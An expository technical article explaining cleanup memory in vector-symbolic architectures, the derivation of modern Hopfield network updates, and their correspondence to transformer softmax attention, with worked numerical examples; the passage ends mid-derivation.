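# Softmax attention as cleanup memory and its equivalence to modern Hopfield networks

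## Vector-symbolic memory and why it needs cleanup

A vector-symbolic architecture (VSA) stores structured data, such as a list or a sentence with a subject and an object, in a single vector of fixed length. Each symbol has its own vector, and a few arithmetic operations combine these vectors into one and take them apart again. Taking them apart yields only a noisy copy of the original symbol's vector. A VSA therefore needs a cleanup memory, which compares the noisy copy with a list of known symbols and returns the one it most resembles. Researchers have proposed softmax attention, the central operation of the transformer networks behind current language models, as a cleanup memory because its formula has the same form as one retrieval step of a modern Hopfield network, a kind of associative memory. Whether attention heads in trained models do clean up vectors in this way is a separate empirical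 question.

Work on VSAs, also called hyperdimensional computing, dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, when critics of neural networks argued that distributed representations could not express the combinatorial structure of language. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021) list a dozen versions in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*. The versions differ in the kind of numbers they use and in how they combine vectors. The survey describes the version from Plate's *Holographic Reduced Representations* (1995) as probably the best known in machine learning. Its statistics are simple enough to work out by hand.

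### Symbols as random vectors

Plate draws the n entries of each symbol's vector independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/n, so the vector has an expected squared length of one. The vector for "dog" is a label that only has to differ from the other labels, so its entries need not encode anything about dogs.

Random labels in high dimensions are almost always dissimilar. The usual measure of similarity is the dot product, or the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. For two independent random vectors, the cosine averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n, which is 1/32, or about 0.03, for n = 1,024. A set of 10,000 symbols contains about 50 million pairs, yet even one pair with a cosine above 0.2 would be unlikely. An n-dimensional space has at most n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of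 nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, as Kleyko and colleagues explain, so 1,024 dimensions are easily enough for 10,000 symbols.

The simplest way to store several vectors in one is to add them, an operation called superposition. The sum of eight random unit vectors has a cosine of about 0.35 with each of the eight and close to zero with unrelated vectors, so a dot product is enough to check whether a given vector is in the sum. Plate compares this to recognising the objects in a multiple-exposure photograph.

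Addition alone loses the grouping, though. If "red", "circle", "blue" and "triangle" are each a vector, the sum for a red circle and a blue triangle is the same as the sum for a blue circle and a red triangle.

### Binding and unbinding

Binding supplies the grouping. It joins two vectors, usually a role (a slot such as "colour" or "subject") and a filler (the item in that slot), into a third. In Plate's scheme the binding operation is circular convolution, here written ⊛. Entry j of z = r ⊛ f is

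zⱼ = Σₖ rₖ fⱼ₋ₖ

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and the subscripts wrap around at n. The result has n entries, like its inputs, and resembles neither of them. Because the result is an ordinary vector of the same size, it can go into further sums and further bindings. Plate writes "Mark ate the fish" as a label for the eating frame plus two bound pairs, **eat** + **agent** ⊛ **mark** + **object** ⊛ **the fish**, and that whole vector can in turn be the filler of a role in a larger sentence. A vector that holds such a sum of bound pairs is a trace.

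Unbinding recovers the filler from the role. Plate does it with circular correlation, which combines the role r with a trace t as

yⱼ = Σₖ rₖ tₖ₊ⱼ

It is not obvious why this should undo convolution, but a case with three entries makes it plain. If t = r ⊛ f, the first entry of the result works out to

y₀ = (r₀² + r₁² + r₂²) f₀ + (r₀r₁ + r₁r₂ + r₀r₂)(f₁ + f₂)

The first bracket is the squared length of r, which is close to one. The second is a sum of products with random signs, which averages to zero. So y₀ is roughly f₀ plus noise, and the other entries behave the same way. Correlation is only an approximate inverse, so it recovers f imperfectly even from a single bound pair.

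The tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990, is an exact alternative. It binds two vectors by storing the product of every entry of one with every entry of the other in an n × n table. If the role vectors are perpendicular to one another, unbinding returns each filler without noise, however many pairs the table holds. But the representation grows quickly with each level of binding. In 1,024 dimensions, one level takes about a million numbers and a second level takes about a billion. *Recursive Binding on a Budget* (Pence, Yamada and Singh, 2026) gives the example of parse trees five levels deep, for which the tensor needs about 3 × 10¹⁰ numbers even when the vectors have only 128 entries. Circular convolution compresses the n × n table to n numbers by adding up the entries along wrapped diagonals, and this compression causes the noise in a VSA.

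A better inverse would remove only a small part of the retrieval noise. Nearly every vector has an exact inverse under convolution, but Plate shows that for ordinary random vectors it amplifies whatever else is in the trace and leaves the result noisier overall. For vectors whose Fourier components all have magnitude one, which Plate calls unitary, the approximate inverse is the exact one. A single pair can then be recovered perfectly, but other pairs in the same trace still interfere.

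### The codebook and the cleanup step

The remedy is to use what the system already has, namely the list of clean symbol vectors. This list is the codebook. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Linearithmic Clean-up for Vector-Symbolic Key-Value Memory with Kroneker Rotation Products*, state the basic procedure in one line. Stack the codebook vectors as the rows of a matrix V. For a noisy vector u, compute all the dot products Vu, find the row i with the largest one, and return that row:

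cleanup(u) = Vᵢ, where i = argmax (Vu)

The output is always an exact copy of a stored vector, though it may be the wrong one. Plate also wanted the memory to signal when no stored vector is close enough to the input, which a threshold on the highest score can do. Kleyko and colleagues define cleanup more loosely, allowing it to return a weighted blend of codebook vectors, though they describe picking the single nearest one as the common practice.

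Unbinding a role from a trace yields the filler plus a scramble of everything else in the trace. The scramble counts as harmless noise only because it resembles no entry in the codebook. If it were stored there as a symbol, it would be a candidate answer during cleanup.

### A worked example

Suppose n = 1,024, the codebook has 10,000 random symbols, and the trace is the sum of eight bound pairs, r₁ ⊛ f₁ to r₈ ⊛ f₈. The fillers come from the codebook, and the roles are separate random vectors. The task is to find f₁ given r₁.

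Correlating r₁ with the trace acts on each of the eight pairs separately and adds the results. The first pair returns f₁ plus the error of the approximate inverse, which has an expected squared length of about 1. Each of the other seven pairs returns a random-looking vector, also of squared length about 1. The eight noise terms are uncorrelated, so their squared lengths add. The unbound vector u therefore consists of a signal of squared length 1 and noise of squared length about 8, so its length is about √9 = 3. This makes u a very poor approximation of f₁, since their dot product is about 1 and their cosine is therefore about 1/3, an angle of about 70 degrees.

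As a clue to the identity of f₁ it is excellent. The scores that matter are the dot products of u with the codebook entries, and Plate's table of variances covers both cases:

| Codebook entry | Expected dot product with u | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right filler, f₁ | 1 | about 13/n | 0.113 |
| A symbol not in the trace | 0 | about 9/n | 0.094 |

The second row has a shortcut. A random symbol vector has a component of about 1/32 in any given direction, u has length 3, and 3/32 is 0.094. (The other seven fillers are wrong answers too, and since they are in the trace their scores spread slightly more, with a standard deviation of about 0.099. This changes nothing of consequence.)

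With nearly 10,000 wrong entries, some will score well by chance. The largest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a score of 0.36 here. The standard upper bound on that average, √(2 ln 10,000) or 4.29 standard deviations, gives 0.40. So the best wrong entry scores around 0.4 and the right one around 1. That gap is more than five standard deviations of the right filler's score, so the argmax will practically never pick a wrong entry.

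Plate explains this odd combination by saying that a trace holds enough information to recognise its contents but far too little to reconstruct them. Identifying eight fillers from a set of 10,000 takes only about 106 bits.

The margin shrinks as the trace fills. With 16 pairs the best wrong entry typically reaches 0.5. With 32 it reaches about 0.7, the right filler's score has itself become more variable, and cleanup picks the wrong symbol perhaps one time in twenty. Plate fitted a formula to the trade-off,

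n ≈ 4.5 (k + 0.7) ln(m / 30q⁴)

for k pairs, m candidate vectors and a probability q of making any error at all. It assumes a harder task than the one above, in which the system does not know the roles and must test every combination of two candidates. Even so, for 1,024 dimensions, eight pairs and 10,000 candidates it puts q below one in a hundred.

The number of pairs a trace can hold is thus roughly proportional to its dimension, which matches simulations by Liu and colleagues. They counted a trace as within capacity only if every pair was retrieved correctly in all 30 random trials. By that strict test, each pair requires on the order of a hundred dimensions. Kanerva (2026), in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's*, more cautiously assumes up to ten vectors at a time in 10,000 dimensions, partly because human working memory seems to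 have a similar limit.

### What happens without cleanup

If we only need to know which symbol filled a role, cleanup is the last step of reading out the answer. It matters more when the unbound vector is the input to another operation, as in any nested structure.

Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did It!*, built a version of the programming language Lisp out of Plate's vectors. A Lisp list is a chain of pairs, each consisting of an item and the rest of the list. They encode a pair by binding its left part to a vector L and its right part to a vector R, adding the two results and a marker for "not a single symbol", and scaling the sum to unit length. To reach the third item of a list, a program takes the right part, then the right part of that, then the left part of that. They include a cleanup in the definition of each of these steps.

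The worked example shows why cleanup is needed between unbindings. Suppose f₁ is itself a trace of eight bound pairs, scaled to unit length, and we want to read one item, g, from it. After the first unbinding, u contains f₁ plus noise of squared length 8. Because of the scaling, g has a weight of only 1/√8 in f₁, so if we unbind again without cleaning up, its expected score is 0.35. The noise from the first step passes through the second unbinding at nearly full size, and the best wrong entry among 10,000 scores about 0.37, which means it outscores g about half the time.

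With a cleanup between the two steps, the second unbinding starts from an exact copy of f₁. The score of g is still 0.35, but the best wrong entry falls to about 0.13, the same ratio as before. The error is back to that of a single step, and it will return there at every further level as long as each cleanup picks the right vector.

Plate's simulation, with 512 dimensions, shows the same pattern. He encoded "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish", with the eating event nested inside the causing event, and asked for the eater. When he cleaned up the inner event before going further, **mark** scored 0.62 and the runner-up 0.47. When he skipped that step, **mark** still came first, but only by 0.27 to 0.23. His symbols are not fully random, since the vectors for people share components for "being" and "person", so the runners-up score closer to the correct answer than they would in the worked example.

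Errors accumulate in Plate's stack as well as in nested structures. Pushing an item binds everything beneath it to a fixed vector, and popping the item unbinds it. Each push and pop corrupts the lower items slightly more, unless the fixed vector is unitary. Overwriting is difficult too. Liu and colleagues point out that replacing the value in a slot requires subtracting the old bound pair from the trace, which a system can do properly only if it first recovers the old value exactly.

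Intermediate cleanup requires the codebook to contain the intermediate results. A system that builds lists must therefore store every sublist as a separate entry, and the codebook grows as the program runs. Cleanup is also much slower than convolution. With a fast Fourier transform, convolution takes on the order of n log n operations, about 10,000 in the example, whereas comparing u with every codebook entry takes about 10 million multiplications. Liu and colleagues therefore regard cleanup as the computational bottleneck of current VSAs, and they speed it up by giving the codebook a special structure.

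Plate treated how to build the memory as a side issue. In his simulations, he kept the vectors in an array and computed all the dot products. He also considered the Hopfield network of the 1980s, a neural network that settles from a distorted pattern into a stored one, but thought it probably a poor candidate because it can store too few vectors for its size. The modern version has a much larger capacity, and Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly, who also used a lookup table, name it as the only candidate that would meet their requirements. It differs from their table only in using a softmax instead of giving all the weight to the best match.

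### A softmax attention head

The softmax function turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. If one score is far above the others, nearly all the weight goes to it, and if the scores are close together, the weights are nearly equal. The scores can first be multiplied by a constant β, called the inverse temperature. A larger β concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a smaller β spreads it more evenly.

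Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, made the softmax the core of the transformer. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. An attention head is a unit that moves information between positions. It multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices, whose entries the model learns in training, and so produces a query, a key and a value. The query represents what the position is looking for, the key is what other positions' queries are compared with, and the value is what the head passes on. For a query q, the head takes the dot product with every key, divides by √dₖ (dₖ is the number of entries in a key), applies the softmax, and returns the sum of the values with those weights. With the queries, keys and values as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

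Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Here V is the matrix of values, not the codebook above. The scores are divided by √dₖ because the dot product of two vectors with independent entries of variance one has variance dₖ. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this scaling, large scores would push the softmax into a region where it hardly responds to small changes, which slows learning. The β of the previous paragraph is 1/√dₖ here, although the model can also sharpen or flatten a head's attention weights by learning longer or shorter queries and keys. In language models that generate text, a mask lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

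A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices. The original model used eight heads, and each computed queries, keys and values of 64 entries from position vectors of 512. The layer joins the eight outputs end to end and multiplies them by another learned matrix to produce a vector of 512 entries. Vaswani and colleagues preferred several heads because a single head averages over everything it attends to, while separate heads can pick up different information from different positions.

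The layer then adds this result to the vector already at the position. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, do the same. Interpretability researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and McCormick (2025) compares it to an assembly line where each module adjusts the vector as it passes. Normalisation aside, the vector at any position is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. This sum is a superposition, so a head that picks out one component is subject to interference from all the others.

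## From Hopfield energy to the attention formula

Softmax attention scores a query against every key at once and returns a weighted sum. The Hopfield network of the 1980s has no softmax and updates one unit at a time until nothing changes. The network's energy function connects the two. It assigns a number to every possible state, and updates never raise this number. Between 2016 and 2020 researchers changed the function three times, and the update rule for the last version is the attention formula.

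### The quadratic energy

In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) wanted a memory that could retrieve a whole item from a fragment. In his example, the memory is given only "& Wannier, (1941)" and should return the full journal citation.

His network has d neurons, each either on or off. He wrote the two states as 1 and 0, but later papers use +1 and −1, which makes the formulas simpler. A stored pattern is a list of d such values. For N patterns x₁ to x_N, the connection between neurons i and j has the strength

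Tᵢⱼ = Σₘ xₘ[i] xₘ[j]

where xₘ[i] is entry i of pattern m. The strength is large and positive if the two neurons agree in most patterns. Neurons have no connection to themselves. Starting from some state σ, the neurons update one at a time in random order. Each adds up the other neurons' values, weighted by the connection strengths, and becomes +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The energy is

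E = −½ Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ σ[i] σ[j]

When neuron i flips, E changes by −Δσ[i] times the weighted sum for that neuron, where Δσ[i] is the change in σ[i]. The update rule gives Δσ[i] the same sign as the sum, so the energy falls. Because there are only finitely many states, the network must eventually stop changing, in a state where no single flip would lower the energy further. The argument requires Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ, which holds for the storage rule above.

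Substituting the storage rule into the energy gives, apart from a constant,

E = −½ Σₘ (xₘ·σ)²

so each pattern contributes the square of its dot product with the state. All the later energies change only what happens to this dot product.

Hopfield also explained why a memory should be nonlinear. A linear network that maps S₁ to O₁ and S₂ to O₂ will map the mixture 0.6 S₁ + 0.4 S₂ to 0.6 O₁ + 0.4 O₂, which is usually meaningless. His network would most probably return O₁. A cleanup memory also has to return one stored item rather than a mixture.

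### Polynomial and exponential energies

Hopfield's network stops working when it holds too many patterns, because it then settles into blends that match none of them. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, put this down to the square. Many patterns contribute similar amounts to the energy, and the energy falls too slowly as the state approaches any one of them. They replaced the square with a general function F,

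E = −Σₘ F(xₘ·σ)

and studied F(x) = xⁿ, where n is now an exponent and not a dimension. Each neuron takes whichever of its two values gives the lower energy. With n = 2 this is the old network.

A network of 100 neurons that stores 1,000 random patterns illustrates the effect of a higher exponent. If its state agrees with one pattern in 80 of the 100 entries, their dot product is 80 − 20 = 60, while the state's dot product with each of the other patterns is typically around ±10. Flipping one neuron changes each dot product by 2, so the right pattern pulls the neuron towards its correct value with a strength proportional to the slope of F at 60. The wrong patterns pull in random directions, each with a strength proportional to the slope of F at around ±10, and their combined pull grows with the square root of their number.

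| F(x) | Pull of the right pattern ÷ typical combined pull of the others |
|---|---|
| x² | 0.19 |
| x³ | 0.66 |
| x⁴ | 1.8 |
| x⁶ | 8 |

With the square, the right pattern can't be distinguished from the noise. With the fourth power, roughly one neuron in 25 would still be wrong, and with the sixth, almost none would be.

Krotov and Hopfield give a smaller case that can be checked by hand. Three neurons store the four rows of the truth table for "exclusive or" (two inputs and an output that is +1 only if the inputs differ). With n = 2, all eight states have the same energy, so the energy doesn't distinguish the right output from the wrong one. With n = 3, the energy is proportional to the product of the three values, which is lowest for exactly the four stored rows. The network then gives the right output even though it stores more patterns than it has neurons.

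Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a Model of Associative Memory with Huge Storage Capacity*, took F(x) = eˣ as the natural limit as n goes to infinity. Chiueh and Goodman had analysed a memory with exponential units much earlier, in *High-capacity exponential associative memories*. In the example above, the largest wrong dot product would be about 32, and e⁶⁰ is about a trillion times e³². Demircigil and colleagues prove that the number of random patterns can grow exponentially with d and the network will still repair a fixed fraction of flipped entries, with a probability that approaches one as d grows. It needs only one update of each neuron, which matters for the comparison with attention.

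### The log-sum-exp energy and its update

These networks all have two-valued neurons. Attention works on vectors of real numbers, and training by gradient descent needs formulas that can be differentiated. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, therefore extended the exponential energy to continuous patterns and states. They took the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, introduced an inverse temperature β, and added a quadratic term. With ξ for the state, the energy is

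E(ξ) = −(1/β) log Σₘ exp(β xₘ·ξ) + ½ ξ·ξ + constant

The first term is minus the log-sum-exp function, a smooth version of the maximum. When β is large, this term is close to minus the largest dot product. On its own, it would fall without limit as the state grew longer in the direction of a pattern. The earlier networks did not have this problem because their two-valued states all have the same length, but a continuous state needs the quadratic term to keep it finite.

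The shape of the energy is easier to picture in another form. If all patterns have the same length, E is −1/β times the logarithm of the average of N bell-shaped bumps, exp(−½β‖xₘ − ξ‖²), one centred on each pattern. When β is high, the bumps are narrow and each pattern lies near the bottom of its own valley in E. As β decreases, the bumps widen until neighbouring patterns share one valley, with its lowest point somewhere between them.

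The update rule comes from the concave-convex procedure, a general method for minimising the sum of a convex (bowl-shaped) function and a concave (dome-shaped) one. In the energy, the quadratic term is convex and the negative log-sum-exp term is concave. The procedure replaces the concave term with its tangent plane at the current state and then minimises the resulting function exactly.

For the tangent we need the gradient of log-sum-exp. Differentiating the logarithm puts the sum of exponentials in the denominator, and differentiating the sum leaves each pattern multiplied by its own exponential. The gradient is therefore Σₘ pₘxₘ, where p = softmax(βXᵀξ) and X is the matrix with the patterns as its columns. In short, it is Xp. The function left to minimise is ½ ξ·ξ − ξ·(Xp), with p held at its current value. Its gradient is ξ − Xp, which is zero at

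ξ_new = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

The softmax appears in the update because it is the gradient of log-sum-exp. A concave function never rises above its tangent planes, so the replacement energy is never below the true energy, and the two are equal at the current state. Moving to the minimum of the replacement therefore cannot raise the true energy.

Hopfield's mixture shows the role of β. Let x₁ and x₂ be two perpendicular patterns of length one, and suppose the state starts at 0.6 x₁ + 0.4 x₂. With β = 10, the first update gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, the second gives 0.9995 and 0.0005, and the state then stays very close to x₁. With β = 1, the first update gives 0.55 and 0.45, the second gives 0.525 and 0.475, and the state approaches an even blend. For these two patterns, the final state favors x₁ if β is above 2 and is an even blend otherwise.

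Both end states are fixed points, which the update leaves unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues distinguish fixed points near a single pattern, a global fixed point that averages over all patterns, and metastable states that average over a group of similar patterns. Only reaching a fixed point near a single pattern would count as cleanup.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Ramsauer and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that, from any starting state, the energy converges to its value at some fixed point. They call this global convergence because it holds for every starting state, but the network may not reach the lowest energy.

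Theorem 2 shows that the steps between successive states shrink towards zero and that every limit point of the sequence is a stationary point, where the slope of the energy is zero. If there are finitely many stationary points at the final energy level, the state converges to one of them. Otherwise, the theorem does not rule out the state drifting ever more slowly along a connected set of them. A stationary point can be a saddle instead of a minimum.

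This rules out endless cycling, but it is a weak guarantee for a memory, because both theorems also hold for the β = 1 network above, which blends all the patterns it stores. Proving that the state ends near the right pattern requires an assumption about how far apart the patterns are, which other theorems in the paper make.

### A second derivation from two groups of neurons

Krotov and Hopfield (2020), in *Large Associative Memory Problem in Neurobiology and Machine Learning*, considered the logarithm in this derivation heuristic because the earlier networks do not require it. They also questioned whether a cubic energy is biologically plausible, since it needs connections that join three neurons at once and a synapse joins only two.

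Their network has feature neurons, whose activities v make up the state, and hidden neurons with activities h, one for each stored pattern. The patterns themselves are the connection strengths between the two groups, and neurons within a group have no connections to each other:

τ_f dv/dt = X f(h) − v

τ_h dh/dt = Xᵀ g(v) − h

Here f(h) and g(v) are the outputs of the two groups, and the constants τ_f and τ_h set how slowly each group responds. Krotov and Hopfield derive each group's output as the gradient of a function of its activities. If both functions are convex, the system has an energy that never rises.

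Now let the hidden neurons respond much faster than the feature neurons. They are then always in balance, with h = Xᵀg(v), and drop out of the equations. What remains depends on the choice of functions. If g returns the sign of each activity and f acts on each hidden neuron separately, the energy reduces to the polynomial or the exponential one. If the hidden neurons' function is log-sum-exp and the feature neurons' is ½ v·v, then f is the softmax, g leaves v as it is, and the energy is that of Ramsauer and colleagues with β = 1. The equation for the state becomes

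τ_f dv/dt = X softmax(Xᵀv) − v

A computer has to advance this in steps of some length Δt:

v_new = v + (Δt/τ_f) [X softmax(Xᵀv) − v]

If Δt equals τ_f, the old state cancels and only X softmax(Xᵀv) is left, which is the update of Ramsauer and colleagues. With a shorter step, the new state would keep part of the old one.

*A Biologically Plausible Dense Associative Memory with Exponential Capacity* points out that winner-take-all competition in the hidden layer ties each hidden neuron to a single memory, so the number of memories grows only in proportion to the number of hidden neurons. Plate's array of clean vectors had the same limit. An attention head already computes one score per key, so the limit adds no work there.

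### From the update rule to attention

The rest is a change of notation. Ramsauer and colleagues start with a set of vectors to be stored, the rows of a matrix Y, and a set of vectors to look up, the rows of R. Learned matrices map both into a shared space with dₖ dimensions, which gives keys K = YW_K and queries Q = RW_Q. With the keys as patterns, the queries as states and β = 1/√dₖ, one update of all the queries at once is

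softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) K

This returns weighted averages of keys. Multiplying these averages by another matrix W_V gives softmax(QKᵀ/√dₖ) V with V = KW_V, which has the form Vaswani and colleagues gave for attention. In self-attention, R and Y are the same set of token vectors.

| Cleanup memory | Hopfield network | Attention head |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy vector | State ξ | Query |
| Codebook entry | Stored pattern xₘ | Key |
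| Pick the single best match | β → ∞ | Very large differences between scores |
| No counterpart | No counterpart | Value matrix |

The correspondence is algebraically exact, but it covers only one Hopfield update followed by a linear map. The attention heads in a transformer differ from Hopfield retrieval in several ways.

### Where attention departs from Hopfield retrieval

A Hopfield network iterates, while a transformer layer applies attention once. This matters little for cleanup, since a codebook lookup also takes one step, and Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single update is enough when the patterns are well separated and the query starts close to the right one. (The mixture above does not start close, but one update with β = 10 still gets it 88% of the way.) Theorems 1 and 2 are largely irrelevant to attention, because they describe what happens when the update is repeated without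 limit. A stack of layers does not supply this repetition, because the value matrix takes the output out of the space of the queries. Ramsauer and colleagues note in their appendix that repeated updates must map the result back into that space each time, and that only a single or final update can skip this.

Separate query and key projections also preserve the equivalence within one step, because they map both vectors into the same dₖ-dimensional space, where an ordinary dot product compares them. If the output becomes the next input, however, the proof that the energy falls no longer applies. A Hopfield network uses the same matrix to compare and to write, but an attention head compares with W_Q and W_K and writes with W_V, which makes its connections asymmetric.

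Poc-López and Aguilera (2024), in *Dynamical Mean-Field Theory of Self-Attention Neural Networks*, analysed such a loop. Their model is a single attention layer with weights and tokens made of +1s and −1s, a context of four tokens, and no residual connection or feed-forward layer. Each output token becomes part of the next input. At some output temperatures the model fell into periodic cycles, and at others it behaved quasi-periodically or chaotically. They chose the random seed and the other parameters by hand, partly to get a variety of behaviour, so the results don't establish how typical these behaviours are. Asymmetric connections remove the guarantee that a Hopfield network will settle, but when Hopfield tried random ones with 30 neurons, most runs still ended in a stable state.

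A more substantial difference is in the values. In Ramsauer and colleagues' formula, each value is a linear function of its key. In a transformer, values have their own matrix and are computed from the full token vector, which is much longer than a key, so a value can carry information that its key lacks. This makes attention a heteroassociative memory, which returns a vector associated with the matching pattern. Hopfield networks and cleanup memories are autoassociative and return the matching pattern itself.

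Much of the retrieval analysis still applies after this change, because it concerns the softmax weights. If the right key gets a weight of 1 − ε, the output differs from that key's value by at most 2ε times the length of the longest value, whatever the values are. But the formula doesn't guarantee that this value is a clean version of what the query resembled, so a head that cleans up must have learned values with this property.

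The residual stream is a further complication. In the derivation by Ramsauer and colleagues, the retrieved vector replaces the state, whereas a transformer adds it to the state. Their description of their layer with skip connections as identical to the transformer is fair only as a description of the architecture. Krotov and Hopfield's step-length formula brings the two updates closer. When Δt is half of τ_f, the new state is half the old state plus half the retrieved vector. This is the transformer's sum divided by two, and a normalisation layer would remove that factor. The comparison only works if the head writes its output into the same space as the state.

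For cleanup, though, the old noise remains after the addition. The unbound vector in the earlier worked example had a cosine of 0.33 with the right filler. Adding a perfect copy of that filler, with length one, doubles the signal and leaves the noise unchanged, which raises the cosine to only 0.58. To do better, the model would have to cancel the noise or write the clean copy to a part of the residual stream that later layers can read separately.

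The most important difference for cleanup is where the patterns come from. Shim (2021) points out in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Transformers* that the Hopfield analysis finds fixed points for a fixed set of patterns, whereas a transformer's patterns are the token vectors, which change at every layer. A VSA codebook is permanent, but self-attention computes its keys from the current input, so a symbol absent from that input may have no key. Each key is also computed from a residual stream vector that is itself a superposition, so even if the head retrieved one key perfectly, its output could still be noisy unless the key and value matrices had filtered out the noise first.

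Some forms of attention are closer to a codebook. Ramsauer and colleagues built a layer whose stored patterns are fixed or learned and do not depend on the input. They put the original transformer's encoder-decoder attention in the same category because the decoder retrieves from a finished set of encoder outputs. Most current language models have only a decoder and rely on self-attention.

### The learned projections

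Shim's main objection is that the Hopfield interpretation starts by ignoring the weight matrices, although these are the only parameters an attention layer learns. He calls this oversight "deeply problematic" and says that his own theory, which treats attention plus the residual connection as a gradient step that increases log-sum-exp, has the same flaw. The simplest remedy would be to treat the matrices as distortions of space, but each head has its own matrices, so a multi-head layer would add gradient steps from differently distorted spaces, and Shim sees no coherent meaning in that sum. The feed-forward layers also fit neither theory.

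Masumura and Taki (2025) offer a partial answer in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*. They return to the two groups of neurons and let the connections from feature to hidden neurons differ from those in the other direction. The feature-to-hidden connections then absorb the query and key projections, and the hidden-to-feature connections become the values. Ordinary attention is the limiting case in which the hidden neurons respond instantly and Δt equals τ_f. This gives all three learned matrices a place in the network, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the proof that the energy falls no longer holds when the connections differ in the two directions.

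They then drop the assumption of instant response. The hidden neurons correspond to the attention scores, so slower hidden neurons mean that each layer's scores carry over into the next. In their "modern Hopfield attention", the update at layer n is

hₙ = α′hₙ₋₁ + (1 − α′) qₙKₙᵀ

xₙ₊₁ = αxₙ + (1 − α) softmax(hₙ)Vₙ

where x is the token vector, q its query, and h a running average of the scores. The term αxₙ is a skip connection, so this version also accounts for the residual stream, at least in a weighted form. Setting both α and α′ to zero gives back plain attention.

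The change adds no trainable parameters. Masumura and Taki trained GPT-2 models from scratch on Wikipedia text with both constants at 0.5. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 22.87 to 20.70 for the small model and from 20.85 to 19.61 for the medium one. With the newer LLaMA architecture, perplexity fell much less, from 14.49 to 14.29 on the same data. An image classifier trained on ImageNet improved from 76.1% to 77.1% with the constants at 0.7.

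Their explanation is that carrying scores over counteracts rank collapse, the tendency of token vectors in deep transformers to become nearly identical. They prove a weaker bound on the rate of collapse for networks made only of attention layers. In a four-layer image model without skip connections, the change raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57% to 86%, but at twelve layers both versions were at chance. The test that varies α and α′ separately is less convincing because they ran it on their smallest image model with CIFAR-100, where ordinary attention had scored higher than theirs.

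These gains are a good argument for using Hopfield networks as a source of design ideas, but they are weak evidence about what ordinary attention heads do, because they come from models with a different design. Masumura and Taki mention that other researchers had already passed attention scores between layers for practical reasons, so the benefit may have nothing to do with memory retrieval. The reply also answers only half of Shim's objection, since it shows where the learned matrices belong in a Hopfield network but does not predict what values they should take after training.

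## Which part of attention unbinds and which part cleans up

The match with Hopfield retrieval does not establish which vector-symbolic operation an attention head performs. Reading an item from a trace takes two operations, unbinding and then cleanup, but attention is a single formula. Two accounts differ on which parts of the formula correspond to each operation.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Attention as Binding*, treats the softmax as the unbinding step. In this account, a key is the role a token plays, a value is the filler, and a query is a cue for the role. The softmax turns the match between the query and the keys into weights, and the weighted sum of the values is the unbound filler.

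The cleanup account puts the softmax one step later, after unbinding. The Lisp of Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly unbinds a pair and then cleans up the result, so if the cleanup memory is a modern Hopfield network, its softmax acts on a vector that is already unbound. *HyperSpace* (2026), a framework for encoding spatial data in VSAs, likewise decodes a value from the memory vector first, then offers a Hopfield update as one of two ways to clean it up.

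These accounts can't both be right about the same softmax in the same head. Removing the softmax is the simplest way to see what it contributes.

### Attention without the softmax

Take a single query q, put the keys and values in the columns of K and V, and ignore the scaling. Attention then returns V softmax(Kᵀq). Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, drop the softmax and regroup what remains:

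V(Kᵀq) = (VKᵀ)q = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q

Each term vᵢkᵢᵀ is Smolensky's tensor product binding of a value and its key. The sum of these terms is a trace, and multiplying it by q unbinds it, so a head with no softmax already unbinds. Schlag and colleagues note that Smolensky's roles and fillers translate directly into keys and values. *Triadic Linear Attention* (Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same identification and describes the readout with the query as unbinding.

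The output can also be written as Σᵢ (kᵢ·q)vᵢ. Errors arise because any other value whose key overlaps with the query is added to the output in proportion to that overlap. If there are more key-value pairs than dimensions in a key (dₖ), the keys can't all be perpendicular, so some of this interference is unavoidable.

This is linear attention. Its practical appeal is that the matrix VKᵀ stays the same size however long the text grows.

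### Three pairs and a noisy query

Suppose a head has three keys and three values:

- k₁ = (1, 0, 0) with v₁ = (1, 0)
- k₂ = (0, 1, 0) with v₂ = (0, 1)
- k₃ = (0, 0, 1) with v₃ = (−1, 0)

The query is q = (0.9, 0.3, 0.2), a noisy copy of k₁, so the right answer is (1, 0).

For linear attention, the trace VKᵀ is the matrix with rows (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0). Multiplying it by q gives (0.9 − 0.2, 0.3) = (0.7, 0.3), which includes unwanted contributions from the second and third values.

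For softmax attention, the scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 10, the exponentials are about 8,103, 20 and 7, and the weights are 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001. The output is (0.996, 0.002), which is almost exactly v₁.

The values played no part in computing those weights. Because the keys here are the coordinate axes, the list of weights is also a cleaned-up query, very close to k₁. The same holds for any set of perpendicular keys of length one. If p is the list of softmax weights, then

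Vp = (VKᵀ)(Kp)

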